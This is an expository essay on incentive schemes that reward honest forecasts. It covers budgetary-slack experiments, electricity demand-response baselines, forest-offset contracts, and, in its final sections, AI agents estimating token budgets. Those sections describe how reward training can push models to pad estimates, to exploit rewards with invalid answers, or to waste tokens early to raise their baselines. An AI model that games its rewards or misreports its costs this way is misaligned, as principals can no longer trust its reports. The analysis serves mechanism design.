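Faure-Grimaud and Reiche also show that if a company cannot pay the large first-year fine, a long-term contract can help by spreading the rewards and fines over time. In the earlier example, the contract could repeat the one-year reward of 10 and fine of 30 each year, instead of starting with 50 and 150. Because neither company's costs change, a company that lost in the first year would know it would lose again, so the contract has to stop it from leaving. The regulator does not have to rule out later changes that both sides want. The regulator can use such a contract even with a monopoly that has no current peers, if a competitor with related costs might enter later.

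A principal may also keep its promises because other agents are watching. In *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), a principal deals with many agents and can break its promises to those who have revealed their ability, but if it does, all future agents stop revealing theirs. The principal keeps its word as long as future agents' information is worth more than what it could take from agents whose ability it already knows. Depending on how these two amounts compare, it eventually learns every agent's ability or never learns any. The best contracts in this model pay agents their information rent early, which leaves the principal less to gain by breaking its promises.

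## Laboratory and workplace tests of truth-inducing pay

The schemes described so far assume that agents report whatever pays them best. Since the 1980s, accounting researchers have tested this by paying volunteers to do simple work and letting them propose the budget that determines their bonus. They call padding *budgetary slack* and usually measure it as the percentage by which the budget falls short of what the worker expects to produce, so a budget of zero counts as 100 per cent slack.

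In a typical task, workers use a key to turn numbers into letters, such as 65 into A and 66 into B. Six correct letters make one unit, and a practised worker makes about 15 units in three minutes. Stevens (2002), in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, used a *slack-inducing* formula that paid $1.35 plus 5 cents for each unit above the budget, with no penalty for a shortfall. A *truth-inducing* formula, which has the same form as Weitzman's rule, might pay 10 cents for each budgeted unit and 5 cents for each unit above the budget, and deduct 15 cents for each unit of shortfall. The table shows what a worker who makes 15 units would earn.

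| Budget | Slack-inducing pay | Truth-inducing pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.10 | $0.75 |
| 10 | $1.60 | $1.25 |
| 15 | $1.35 | $1.50 |
| 20 | $1.35 | $1.25 |

Under slack-inducing pay, an honest worker gives up 75 cents a round, more than a third of the possible earnings.

### Caution, and what the superior knows

In 1985 Young found that risk-averse people padded more, as the theory predicts. Young also varied whether the superior knew how much the worker could produce, but this had no significant effect on padding. Workers did feel more social pressure to be truthful when the superior knew, and those who felt more pressure padded less.

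Waller (1988), in *Slack in participative budgeting*, found that switching from slack-inducing to truth-inducing pay significantly reduced padding only among risk-neutral people. This too fits the theory, which predicts that risk-averse managers will report low targets even under Weitzman's rule.

Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) tested both kinds of pay with a manual version of the decoding task. When the superior knew what the worker could do, padding did not differ significantly between the two. When the superior did not know, workers padded significantly less under truth-inducing pay. This is encouraging because superiors need honest reports mainly when they don't already know what workers can do.

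*The effects of pay schemes and ratchets on budgetary slack and performance* (Chow, Cooper and Haddad, 1991) ran the task over several rounds and added a ratchet, which set a minimum budget based on past performance. The ratchet reduced padding as effectively as truth-inducing pay did. In theory, it should also have tempted workers to hold back early on, but Stevens notes that experiments at the time lasted no more than three rounds, so workers had few future budgets to protect.

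### Less padding than self-interest predicts

Under slack-inducing pay, Waller's subjects set budgets averaging 80 per cent of what they expected to produce, although a budget of zero would have paid the most. Both of Chow's experiments had similar results. The subjects may have disliked lying, but they also knew that others could see their output. The experimenters counted it in Waller's experiment, and the workers counted each other's in the 1991 experiment. Some subjects may also have misunderstood the pay formula because they had so few rounds to learn it.

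Stevens tried to rule out both explanations in an experiment with 52 accounting students. They worked at private computers under anonymous numbers, saw 15 worked examples of the pay formula and then completed five paid rounds. An experimenter played the manager. The instructions said that the company would like workers to budget what they expected to produce, but that they were free to choose any figure.

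| What the manager saw | Padding in the last round | Concern for reputation (1–7) | Belief that padding is unethical (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and past output | 36% | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Budget only | 26% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Nothing | 60% | 2.8 | 4.6 |

The average was 41 per cent, higher than in the earlier experiments but far below 100. Students cared less about the manager's opinion when the manager saw less, but their ethical concerns hardly changed. Stevens concluded that people hold back for the sake of their reputation only if somebody is watching, but hold back for ethical reasons even in private. That would explain why students whose manager saw nothing left 40 per cent of the available padding unclaimed.

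The evidence that ethical opinions limit padding is weaker than the table suggests. Students gave these opinions after the work was over, so those who had padded heavily may have played down how wrong it was. Their sense of responsibility, measured by a personality test the day before, had a correlation of only −0.18 with padding, compared with −0.52 for the later opinions. The manager's information made a statistically reliable difference to padding in only one comparison, between managers who saw the budget alone and managers who saw nothing.

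Students also varied widely around these averages. In every round and condition, some padded as little as possible and others as much as possible. When the manager saw nothing, more students moved to the maximum as the rounds went on, so padding might have kept rising after the fifth round.

Stevens had also run the experiment with truth-inducing pay, and *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011) later reported the results. In the last round, students on this pay padded their budgets by 3.6 per cent, compared with 41.1 per cent under slack-inducing pay. This is strong evidence that the formula can work, at least when luck has little effect on output. Students found their output easy to predict, so those who disliked risk had little reason to protect themselves with a low budget.

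The pay formula also affected how the students judged padding. Those on slack-inducing pay thought on average that heavy padding was unethical, while those on truth-inducing pay did not, although both groups understood that the company wanted honest budgets. Hobson and colleagues suggest that people start to see budgeting as a moral question when honesty costs them money. If so, managers who have spent years on truth-inducing pay may have few scruples about padding once the company drops it, though the experiment did not test such a change.

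### Stating a cost or proposing a split

People who leave money unclaimed may dislike lying, or they may think it unfair to take everything. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008), in *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals*, separated these motives with an experiment in which a subordinate knew what a project would cost and kept any funding left over. Some subordinates had to state the cost, while others only proposed how much of the profit the superior should get. The money at stake was the same for both groups, but only the first group could lie about the cost.

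Requiring subordinates to state the cost reduced padding only when the superior had to accept the proposal. Questionnaires suggested that when the superior could reject it, subordinates thought of the exchange as a negotiation. Since most real superiors can reject a budget, this result implied that honesty might matter little in practice.

In *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, Douthit and Stevens (2015) tested this with 120 students. Each project brought in 200 and cost between 0 and 200, and the superior could always refuse to fund it. Students played 20 rounds, with a new partner each time. Only some subordinates knew what the superior earned. The table shows how much of the available padding subordinates claimed.

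| | Proposes a split | States the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Superior's pay known | 56% | 49% |
| Superior's pay hidden | 61% | 41% |

In this setting, an honest report gives the whole profit to the superior, so a subordinate who wants an equal split has to lie. When subordinates cannot see the superior's pay, they care less about equality, and requiring them to state a cost has a much larger effect. Subordinates in companies rarely know what a project earns for their superior, so the hidden-pay result probably applies better to them.

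When pay was hidden, asking subordinates to state their costs raised the superior's average profit from 30 to 49, without any bonus for honesty. In a second experiment, superiors could pay for goodwill by setting the subordinate's salary. Subordinates padded their reported costs less when they were paid more, but the savings did not cover the extra salary.

### Pounds, dollars and shared gains

The unit of measurement can affect honesty. In *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty* (Church, Kuang and Liu, 2019), 81 students requested steel for a factory. The factory needed between 1,000 and 1,500 pounds, at $1 a pound, and only the student knew the exact amount. Students kept 10 per cent of the value of any excess. Some requested the steel in pounds and others in dollars.

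Students who received their gains in cash claimed 74 per cent of the available padding when they reported in pounds, and 93 per cent when they reported in dollars. Church, Kuang and Liu argue that thinking in dollars draws attention to personal gain. Other students received tokens, which they exchanged for cash in another room. They claimed 88 per cent in either unit, perhaps because taking tokens feels less like taking money.

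These students padded much more than Stevens's students did. They also had more to gain, since maximum padding was worth about $25 on average in the round that counted for payment, compared with about 75 cents a round in Stevens's experiment. But the experiments differed in other ways, and Evans and colleagues found in 2001 that people did not lie more when lying paid more. If that is generally true, lowering the sharing rate will discourage padding less than the formulas predict.

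Sharing the proceeds with others can make padding easier to justify. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, found that managers reported less honestly when an assistant received part of the gain, whether or not the assistant would learn of the lie. The most profitable report was the same whether or not the gain was shared, so self-interest alone does not explain the difference. In a second experiment, managers were more honest if they knew the assistant preferred a truthful report. A team bonus may therefore encourage padding in a company where employees expect their colleagues to approve of it.

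### Does paying for honesty suggest that others lie?

A company that starts paying for honest reports may lead employees to think their colleagues have been lying. Cardinaels and Yin (2013), in *Think Twice before Going for Incentives*, tested whether this belief makes people less honest. They paired 80 students as superiors and subordinates. The subordinate knew the project's cost, reported a figure of up to €20 and kept any excess over the true cost.

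For eight rounds, every subordinate received a fixed salary of €4. Each superior then saw the average costs that four of the eight subordinates in the session had reported, and chose a contract for a new subordinate. The superior could keep the fixed salary or replace it with 60 per cent of the difference between €20 and the reported cost.

Adding €1 to the reported cost earns the subordinate €1 under the fixed salary but only 40 cents under the incentive contract, because pay falls by 60 cents. Lying is therefore less profitable under the incentive contract, but still profitable. The incentive contract costs the superior less than the fixed salary only if the reported cost exceeds about €13.30, so a superior who chooses it probably expects high reports.

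Of the 40 superiors, 34 chose the incentive contract. When asked whether others had reported high costs, their subordinates answered 6 on average on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 4.5 for subordinates on the fixed salary. Subordinates who gave higher answers also misreported more. Overall, misreporting did not differ significantly between the two contracts. Cardinaels and Yin concluded that the incentive had made people more honest, but that what it led them to believe about others had cancelled the benefit.

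In a further experiment with 64 students, a coin toss determined the contract. Subordinates then had the same opinion of others under both contracts, which suggests that the superior's choice had influenced their beliefs. If the message sent by that choice had been hiding a benefit from the incentive, the benefit should have appeared once the coin toss removed the message, but it did not. Cardinaels and Yin suggest that the incentive may work only if the superior chooses it, but the simpler explanation is that the incentive had little effect on honesty.

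The main experiment also had only six subordinates on the fixed salary, too few for a reliable comparison. Subordinates gave their opinion of others after they had finished, so those who had lied a lot may have excused themselves by saying that everyone did. However, the result held after an adjustment for how much each had misreported in the first eight rounds. The effect was strongest among the more honest half of the subordinates, but that half included anyone whose average report was below about €17.80. True costs averaged €9.90, so some subordinates in that half could have claimed more than three-quarters of the available padding.

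The danger is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak and concerns a contract under which lying is still profitable. Under a truth-inducing formula, an employee would lose money by lying even if they believed that everybody else lied. A company worried about what the formula would signal to employees can introduce it before seeing any reports, when the choice cannot reveal how they have behaved.

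### Store managers who met their goals

In *An Empirical Examination of Goals and Performance-to-Goal*, Anderson, Dekker and Sedatole (2010) followed 61 stores of an American retailer over ten quarters. The retailer had introduced a bonus based on how a store's sales compared with a goal that its manager had helped to set. After the bonus began, goals were lower but predicted sales more accurately. They contained new information, and managers tended to meet them without beating them.

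Suppose a store could sell $1.1 million but its manager sets a goal of $1 million and sells exactly that. The forecast is accurate, but it is 9 per cent below what the store could have sold, and the company has lost $100,000 of sales. The contractor in the Soviet section also made a padded forecast accurate, by spending the padding. A company that judged this bonus only by forecast accuracy would consider it a success.

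The managers may have had the ratchet in mind, because a store's previous results helped to predict its next goal once the bonus was in place. Anderson and colleagues also linked differences between managers' goals to how much each manager could gain from padding. They found no such differences between the supervisors. This suggests that real managers respond to the incentive to pad, even if students often resist it.

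*The Effects of Reward Type on Employee Goal Setting* (Presslee, Vance and Webb, 2013) studied a company programme in which employees chose their own goals. Employees offered rewards such as merchandise chose easier goals than those offered cash of equal value, and were more committed to reaching them. A formula based only on a reward's value would not predict either difference.

Neither company gave its employees a clean choice between slack-inducing and truth-inducing pay. The main workplace evidence for the truth-inducing formula is still Gonik's own account of its success at IBM, so it is uncertain whether the large effect in Stevens's laboratory would last in a company.

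### Agents without human scruples

Many people in these experiments disliked lying and so padded less than they could have. Others disliked risk and padded even when the formula rewarded honesty. An agent that cared only about its average reward and understood both formulas would pad as much as possible under slack-inducing pay and forecast honestly under truth-inducing pay. Waller's risk-neutral subjects are the closest human comparison, but if they behaved like the rest of the group, they also padded well below the maximum.

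An AI agent may not behave like this either. Language models learn from human writing, and developers often train them to be honest, so a model might report truthfully even when that lowers its reward. The simulated traders described at the start rarely misreported. But experiments on students cannot show how strong this habit is in a model, or whether it would persist through training that rewards padding. Stevens's students had only five rounds to learn what paid best, while a model in training may attempt similar tasks many thousands of times.

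A company with many human managers can also expect some of them to be honest, but copies of the same model are likely to share its habits. If a principal uses a hundred copies, all of them may pad their forecasts, or none may. The principal cannot assume that a model is neutral about risk either. Training for the highest average score gives a model no reason to accept a lower average in exchange for less risk, but it may still have learned from human writing to give cautious estimates.

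Researchers can test for the students' sensitivity to wording more easily in AI agents. They could leave the reward unchanged and ask a model either to state a task's expected cost or to propose a budget for it, in tokens or dollars. If the cost statements proved more honest, a principal could ask for them at almost no expense. The principal would probably still need a formula that rewards honesty, since students who had to state the cost still claimed at least 41 per cent of the available padding.

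## Checking a baseline by random selection

A truth-inducing bonus depends on how a forecast compares with the result, so it can't check a forecast of what would have happened without the reward. Once the reward applies, nobody sees that outcome. Electricity grid operators face this problem in *demand response*, the practice of paying customers to use less when power is scarce. If a factory would have used 10 megawatt-hours on a hot afternoon but uses 6 because of the payment, the meter records only the 6.

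### Padding by using more

Operators commonly estimate a customer's baseline from its recent use. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) describes how California's grid operator does this. The operator averages the customer's use on ten similar days without a request to cut, then scales the average up or down by at most 20 per cent, based on the customer's use in the couple of hours before the event.

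The adjustment allows for a heatwave, but customers can exploit it. Suppose a household normally uses 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) before the event and 10 during it. It pays 15 cents per kWh and earns 50 cents for each kWh it uses below its baseline. If it wastes 2 kWh beforehand, its bill rises by 30 cents and its baseline rises from 10 to 12 kWh, which earns it another $1. The household gains 70 cents, and the grid must supply extra power just before a shortage.

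Inflating the ten-day average is less profitable. Using an extra kWh on each of the ten days costs $1.50 and raises the baseline by 1 kWh, so it is profitable only if those days are used in the baseline for more than three events.

A paper mill in Maine joined a programme in which baseline days counted for much longer. The US federal energy regulator, FERC, describes the case in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). Rumford Paper Company normally generated almost all of its own electricity. During the five days in July 2007 that set its baseline, it ran its generator 30 to 40 megawatts below its usual output and bought replacement power for $120,000. It then returned to its usual output and claimed the fall in its purchases as a saving.

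The baseline stayed the same as long as the grid operator accepted Rumford's daily offer to cut, so Rumford made an offer every working day, nearly always at the lowest permitted price. Over more than six months, New England's consumers paid $3.3 million for reductions that never happened, and $2.8 million of that went to Rumford.

Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to repay the money and accept a $10 million penalty. By then it was bankrupt, so FERC settled for a total of $3.04 million, only $200,000 more than Rumford had received.

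### Calling on a random few

Muthirayan and colleagues propose letting customers report their own baselines and then calling on only some of them, chosen at random, to cut their use. In the simplest version, for each kWh a customer uses below its report, it earns a reward if it was called and pays a penalty if it wasn't. Customers must report before they know whether they will be called.

Let *r* be the reward per kWh, *k* the penalty, *e* the retail price of electricity and α the chance of a call. Adding 1 kWh to the report earns the customer *r* if the call comes. If it doesn't come, the customer can either pay the penalty or use an extra kWh that it doesn't want, and it will choose whichever is cheaper. Padding therefore doesn't pay if

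α*r* ≤ (1 − α) × (the smaller of *k* and *e*).

A customer doesn't gain by reporting too little either, because it loses part of its reward if it is called and gains nothing if it isn't. Truthful reporting is therefore its best choice, whatever other customers report.

The penalty has to be at least α*r*/(1 − α), so it must rise with the chance of a call. In the table, the household would use 10 kWh but reports 14, and the penalty equals the retail price of 15 cents.

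| Chance of a call | Expected extra reward | Expected cost of padding | Net gain from padding | Penalty needed per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.20 | $0.54 | −$0.34 | 5.6 cents |
| 20% | $0.40 | $0.48 | −$0.08 | 12.5 cents |
| 30% | $0.60 | $0.42 | $0.18 | 21.4 cents |
| 50% | $1.00 | $0.30 | $0.70 | 50 cents |

The operator can't fix the problem in the last two rows by raising the penalty, because the household would avoid a penalty of 50 cents by wasting 4 kWh at 15 cents each, just as the contractor in the Soviet section used up its padding to make its forecast accurate. The operator therefore has to keep the chance of a call at or below *e*/(*r* + *e*), which is 23 per cent here. Above that limit, the household profits from every padded unit and reports the highest baseline it can.

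This version is expensive because every customer gets the same reward, which has to be high enough to persuade the most reluctant one. In the full version, customers also report how much a kWh is worth to them. The operator sorts them into groups, picks a group at random, and calls on the members with the lowest values until it has the reduction it needs. Each member's reward depends on the values other members report, so its own report can affect whether it is called on but not the size of its reward.

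Muthirayan and colleagues calculate the cost for customers who value a kWh at between 30 cents and $1.30. The simple version costs $1.51 for each kWh saved and the full version 84 cents, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 71 cents. The proof that honesty is best in the full version assumes that customers don't know how the operator forms the groups. Groups with higher reported values earn higher rewards, so customers who knew this might exaggerate how much they value a kWh to get into a better-paid group.

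### When customers can't predict their own use

A household doesn't know exactly how much electricity it will use tomorrow. Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019), in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, allow for this and replace the penalty with one that grows with the square of the gap between report and use, in either direction. If the penalty is the squared gap divided by 2λ, the customer pads its report by an average of

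(*d* + λ) × α*r*/(1 − α),

where *d* is the number of extra kWh the customer would use if the price fell by $1 per kWh.

A customer always gains from some padding because a squared penalty is almost zero for a small gap. The customer keeps padding until the expected penalty for one more unit, (1 − α) × gap/λ, equals the expected extra reward, α*r*. This produces the λ term in the formula. The *d* term arises because customers who receive no call use a little more electricity to bring their use closer to the report. A steeper penalty reduces λ but leaves *d* unchanged, so beyond a certain point the operator can reduce padding only by lowering the reward or the chance of a call.

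In the paper's example, with a reward of 5 cents and a 10 per cent chance of being called, customers inflate their baselines by about 2 to 3 per cent of their normal use. With a 50 per cent chance, they would inflate them by 16 to 26 per cent. Under a recent-use baseline with an adjustment for the previous day, the same customers would inflate their baselines by more than 13 per cent if they knew a day ahead that an event was coming.

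Honest customers also pay penalties in this version because their use varies by chance, and some may refuse to join. The operator can waive the penalty for gaps below a set size, but customers may then pad their reports by up to that amount. Customers with the most variable use need the largest allowance, so their reports are the least reliable.

### What random selection costs

Suppose an operator needs to save 10 kWh and each customer can save half a kWh. The operator needs 20 customers if it can call on all of them, but 200 if it must limit each customer's chance of being called to 10 per cent. In simulations by Muthirayan and colleagues, lowering this chance reduced the operator's total cost until the chance reached about 10 or 20 per cent. Below that, the cost of signing up more customers outweighed the benefit of more honest reports.

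An operator that can't recruit more customers loses savings instead. Its 200 customers could save 100 kWh in total, but it can use only 10 kWh. Random selection suits demand response because an operator often needs only a small part of what its customers could save. A principal that wants every available saving pays much more for honest baselines.

Random selection can also provide a baseline without any reports. The operator could call on 10 of 100 similar customers and use the average consumption of the other 90 as the baseline. As under Shleifer's rule, no customer could raise its own baseline, but the comparison would be imprecise. If each customer's use has a standard deviation of 5 kWh, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard deviation of about 1.7 kWh, which could easily hide a saving of 2 kWh per customer. If the operator called on 1,000 of 10,000 customers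 instead, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to about 0.17 kWh.

### Paying for forests that might have stood anyway

Carbon offsets also depend on a baseline that cannot be observed, but it covers years instead of an afternoon. An owner sells credits for keeping forest that it would otherwise have cleared, and only the owner knows what it would have done. Mason (2018), in *Optimal Contracts for Discouraging Deforestation with Risk Averse Agents*, notes that the United States lost about 1.3 million of its roughly 400 million acres of nonfederal forest each year between 1982 and 1997. A payment for every forested acre would therefore go almost entirely to land that nobody was about to clear.

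Mason and Plantinga (2013), in *The additionality problem with offsets*, instead design a menu of contracts. In each contract, the government pays a price for every forested acre and takes back a lump sum.

Suppose that without any payment, owner A would keep 40 acres of forest and owner B would keep 50. The government can't tell them apart. For each owner, the cost of keeping an extra acre starts near zero and rises by $10 with each one, so a price of $100 per acre adds 10 acres and a price of $50 adds 5.

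| Contract | Owner A | Owner B |
|---|---|---|
| $50 an acre, minus $2,125 | Adds 5 acres, profit $0 | Adds 5 acres, profit $500 |
| $100 an acre, minus $5,000 | Adds 10 acres, loses $500 | Adds 10 acres, profit $500 |

A takes the first contract. B is indifferent between the two, so a slightly smaller deduction makes it choose the second. The government then pays $125 to A and about $1,000 to B for 15 extra acres. A uniform subsidy would need a price of $75 to add the same 15 acres and would cost $7,875. B's profit is its information rent.

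Plantinga, in *How well can we predict land use?*, gives simulated costs in millions of dollars for three areas.

| Area | Extra forest (acres) | Government cost, menu | Government cost, subsidy | Owners' cost, menu | Owners' cost, subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 181,000 | 12.0 | 59.5 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Minnesota | 1,262,000 | 84.5 | 163.0 | 31.6 | 19.8 |
| Western Oregon and Washington | 7,000 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

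The menu costs the government much less, but it raises the owners' costs because it doesn't always get the extra forest from the cheapest land. Mason and Plantinga (2011) estimate that the menu would save the government about $4 billion a year on an extra 50 million acres nationwide.

These savings depend on the government knowing how owners' baselines are distributed and how owners respond to payment. If it overestimates what A would keep without payment, it takes back too much and A refuses the contract. If it underestimates that amount, it pays for trees that were never at risk.

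### Larger areas and smaller errors

Most offset programmes assign each project a baseline and let the owner decide whether to join. Owners join if their baseline is too generous and stay out if it is too strict, so the regulator's errors don't cancel out.

Suppose 100 forests would each lose 10 hectares. The regulator predicts a loss of 15 hectares for half of them and 5 for the other half, and uses these predictions as baselines. Owners can prevent the loss at a cost of $60 a hectare, and a credit for one hectare sells for $100. Owners with a baseline of 15 would each spend $600 to earn $1,500, so they join. Owners with a baseline of 5 would each spend $600 to earn $500, so they stay out. The programme issues 750 credits for 500 hectares saved, and the forests outside it still lose 500 hectares.

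With one baseline for the whole region, the errors cancel. The regulator predicts a total loss of 1,000 hectares, and the region joins and earns 1,000 credits for saving 1,000 hectares. Van Benthem and Kerr (2013), in *Scale and Transfers in International Emissions Offset Programs*, find that assigning a single baseline to a region or nation improves efficiency and reduces what buyers pay sellers.

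Paying less for each credit is a poor substitute. If the price in the example fell to $30, even the owners with generous baselines would stop protecting their forests. An owner that never planned to clear anything but had a baseline of 5 would still collect $150, because its credits cost it nothing. *Bigger is Better* (van Benthem and Kerr, 2011), an earlier version of the analysis, finds that such discounts lower the share of credits that represent real savings. Stricter baselines generally raise that share, but they drive away some owners who would have saved forest.

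Prediction tends to improve with scale. Plantinga reports that statistical models of land use in Alabama predicted the state's forest area in 1992 to within 2 per cent, but expects significant errors for individual owners. Using a larger area doesn't reduce errors that affect every forest at once. If a fall in crop prices meant that each forest would have lost only 6 hectares, the region would still earn 1,000 credits, 400 of them for forest that was never at risk. Millard-Ball (2013), in *The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading*, simulated baselines for whole national transport sectors and found them so uncertain that crediting was likely to be extremely unattractive in practice.

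Under a regional baseline, the regional government also has to persuade individual owners to keep their trees. If it pays them for savings against their own baselines, it faces the original problem again.

### Matched comparison areas

A regulator can avoid forecasting by measuring what happens to similar land outside the project. It finds areas with the same past clearing, soil, slope and distance from roads, and uses their later losses as the baseline. This corrects for a fall in crop prices, because the price affects both the project and the comparison areas.

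Suppose a developer predicts that a forest of 10,000 hectares will lose 10 per cent of its trees, and it then loses 3 per cent. Measured against the developer's baseline, the project saved 700 hectares. If matched areas lost 4 per cent, the project saved only 100 hectares.

Matching corrects only for differences the regulator can observe. Owners who volunteer may already care more about their forests than their neighbours do, and the project would then get credit for the effect of those preferences. Loggers may also move from the project into the comparison areas, which raises the baseline and makes the project look better than it is.

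Random selection would deal with the first of these problems. If a programme accepted half of its applicants by lottery and measured clearing on the land of the other half, both groups would consist of owners who wanted to join. The programme would need many similar applicants and would have to leave half of them unpaid while some of their forest was cleared.

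## AI agents that estimate or set their own budgets

Forest owners and paper mills know that a higher baseline earns them more money. The AI agents in the forecasting studies described at the start had nothing to gain from a higher baseline, so their low estimates are not evidence of honesty.

### Optimism when nothing depends on the estimate

Lin and colleagues had each of five models solve box-pushing puzzles, search for facts, repair real software and run a simulated warehouse. Each model first worked through a task with no limit on the resources it could use. The researchers then replayed the record to the same model, stopping after every turn to tell it how much it had used so far and ask how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The estimates were in tokens, except in the warehouse, where they covered money, weeks and storage space.

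Replaying a finished run keeps the resources used for estimating separate from those used for the task. It also prevents a model from making its estimate come true by using more resources, as the contractor in the Soviet section could.

The ranges' hit rate varied from zero to 50 per cent across the twenty pairings of model and task. In every pairing, models tended to underestimate at every stage of the run. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones on the same task. On runs that eventually failed, models still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget.

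An agent that starts out optimistic can still learn to pad its estimates, though it takes longer. Suppose a model needs 100,000 tokens for a type of task, and its estimates vary between 70,000 and 90,000 across attempts. If its reward is the number of tokens saved against its own estimate, every attempt gets a negative reward, but an estimate of 90,000 gives a smaller loss than one of 70,000. Training therefore makes higher estimates more likely, and nothing in the reward stops them from rising past 100,000.

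Optimism can also hide padding. If a model's true estimate is 80,000 tokens but it reports 100,000 and then uses 100,000, the report will look accurate. To detect the padding, the principal would have to ask the same model for estimates on the same tasks with and without the reward.

Lin and colleagues trained one small model with a reward for its estimates. When they showed it examples of good estimates before this training, the share of its ranges that contained the resources a puzzle actually required rose from 10.5 to 47 per cent. When they skipped the examples, the model either declared every task impossible or exploited the reward with invalid answers. In both cases its answers followed the reward and gave no information about the resources it needed, although it wasn't padding its estimates.

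Estimates can be useful even when agents aren't rewarded for them. If the agents had stopped as soon as they called a task impossible, they would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens on failed runs, and their success rates would have fallen by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent rewarded only for finishing would have less reason to say that a task was impossible.

### What the interval score rewards

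Lin and colleagues score each range on successful runs. A range that misses the actual remaining cost *R* scores zero. One that contains it scores

1 − (width of the range)/*R*,

or zero if the range is wider than *R*. A forecaster therefore wants a range that is narrow but likely to hit.

This score does not elicit any fixed quantile. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to remaining costs of 80, 100 and 120. Its best range is 80 to 120, which scores 0.59 on average. If the three costs are instead 50, 100 and 150, the full range scores 0.11, and the best range is 100 to 150, which scores 0.39. The best range covers every possible cost in the first case but only two of the three in the second, so the principal can't tell from the range what probability the model assigns to costs outside it.

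The same is true of smooth distributions. Let *g*(*R*) be the density of the model's beliefs and let the range run from *l* to *h*. If the range is narrower than *l*, the best upper end satisfies

(*l*/*h*)*g*(*h*) = ∫ *g*(*R*)/*R* d*R*, taken from *l* to *h*.

The left side of the condition depends on how likely the cost is to fall right at the upper end. A quantile depends on the chance that the cost exceeds it, which doesn't appear in the condition.

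The score also favours high ranges, because it divides the width by the actual cost. In the first example, 100 to 120 scores 0.54 and 80 to 100 scores 0.52, although each covers two of the three possibilities. A model maximising its score would therefore tend to guess high, so the score does not explain the optimism.

Applying the Soviet penalty to each end of the range would fix the problem. For a 90 per cent range, the forecaster could lose 1 point for each token of width and 20 points for each token by which actual use falls outside the range. Raising the upper end by one token loses 1 point for certain and saves 20 if actual use is higher. The forecaster should therefore stop raising it where the chance of higher use is 5 per cent, and the same argument applies to the lower end.

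### Forecasts from outside the agent

A principal could instead get its forecast from a program that does not receive the reward. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents one that learns from records of completed runs and predicts without a language model. The paper tests it on four sets of tasks with six agent models.

An agent's cost is hard to predict partly because each call to the model includes the text from earlier steps, and the provider charges for that text again. If one stage adds 5,000 tokens of text and 20 calls follow, that text adds 100,000 tokens to the bill. The program therefore predicts the number of calls and the growth of the text separately, then combines the two predictions.

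Before the work began, the program's average error was 2.2 per cent higher than that of the best of four other methods, and it did worse than the best one in 15 of 24 pairings of model and task. When GPT-5.4 repaired software, the program's estimate was off by 144,000 tokens on average and the agent's own by 152,000. The program's estimates of uncertainty were much better than the agents'. At the start of a task, its 90 per cent ranges contained the outcome 82 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the agents' ranges.

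The program's forecasts improved once a run was under way, with an average error 28 per cent below the best rival's. But a principal can't safely use these later forecasts as a baseline, because they depend on how many tokens the agent has already used. An agent could raise its baseline by wasting tokens early in the run, like the household that used extra electricity just before an event. Even the opening forecast is only safe if the agent's past runs don't affect it. Otherwise, using fewer tokens in one run would lower the agent's baselines in later runs, and the ratchet effect would return.

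### A model that announces a budget

In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write down a token budget before solving a mathematics problem and then keep to it. They first gave the model examples of solved problems, with each solution's actual length filled in as the budget, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

Let *f* be the announced budget, *c* the number of tokens the model uses and *w* the tolerance, the fraction by which *c* may differ from *f*. A correct answer scores 0.5 if its length is outside the tolerance, and a wrong answer scores −0.5. Inside the tolerance, the scores are

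correct answer: 0.75 + 0.25 cos θ

wrong answer: −0.25 − 0.25 cos θ

where θ = π(*c*/*f* − 1 + *w*)/(2*w*). This angle runs from zero at the shortest permitted length to π at the longest. A correct answer therefore scores 1 if it is as short as the tolerance allows and 0.75 if it uses exactly its budget. A wrong answer scores best if it is as long as the tolerance allows, which Li and colleagues intended as encouragement to think longer about hard problems.

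The model also loses 0.4 if the untrained model answered the same question correctly and the budget exceeds the length of that answer. A response in the wrong format scores −1.

Training shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by an average of 61 per cent across three tests. Its accuracy rose on the two easier tests and fell by about one percentage point on the hardest. A 7-billion-parameter model's answers became 48 per cent shorter. On the easiest test, Li and colleagues found that almost all the shortening they examined came from dropping filler such as "let me check".

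Much of the saving did not depend on the budget. The table gives the smaller model's average answer length in tokens before training, after training with a reward only for format and correctness, and after training with the full reward.

| Test | Before training | Format and correctness only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2,865 | 1,258 | 1,232 |
| MATH500 (harder problems) | 5,327 | 3,123 | 2,327 |
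| AIME 2025 (competition problems) | 14,444 | 11,095 | 4,288 |

The simpler reward achieved 98 per cent of the saving on the easiest test but only a third on the hardest, so the budget terms mattered most for long problems.

### How the reward leads to padding

Below the cap, a response's score depends on the ratio of its length to its budget, but not on the size of either. A correct answer of 800 tokens with a budget of 1,000 scores the same as one of 3,200 tokens with a budget of 4,000.

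The model still has some incentive to announce a low budget because it doesn't know the cap. If the caps for similar questions are spread evenly between 2,000 and 6,000, a budget of 4,000 exceeds half of them and loses 0.2 on average. A budget below 2,000 exceeds none of them, so lowering it further gains nothing. No budget counts as too high on questions that the untrained model failed.

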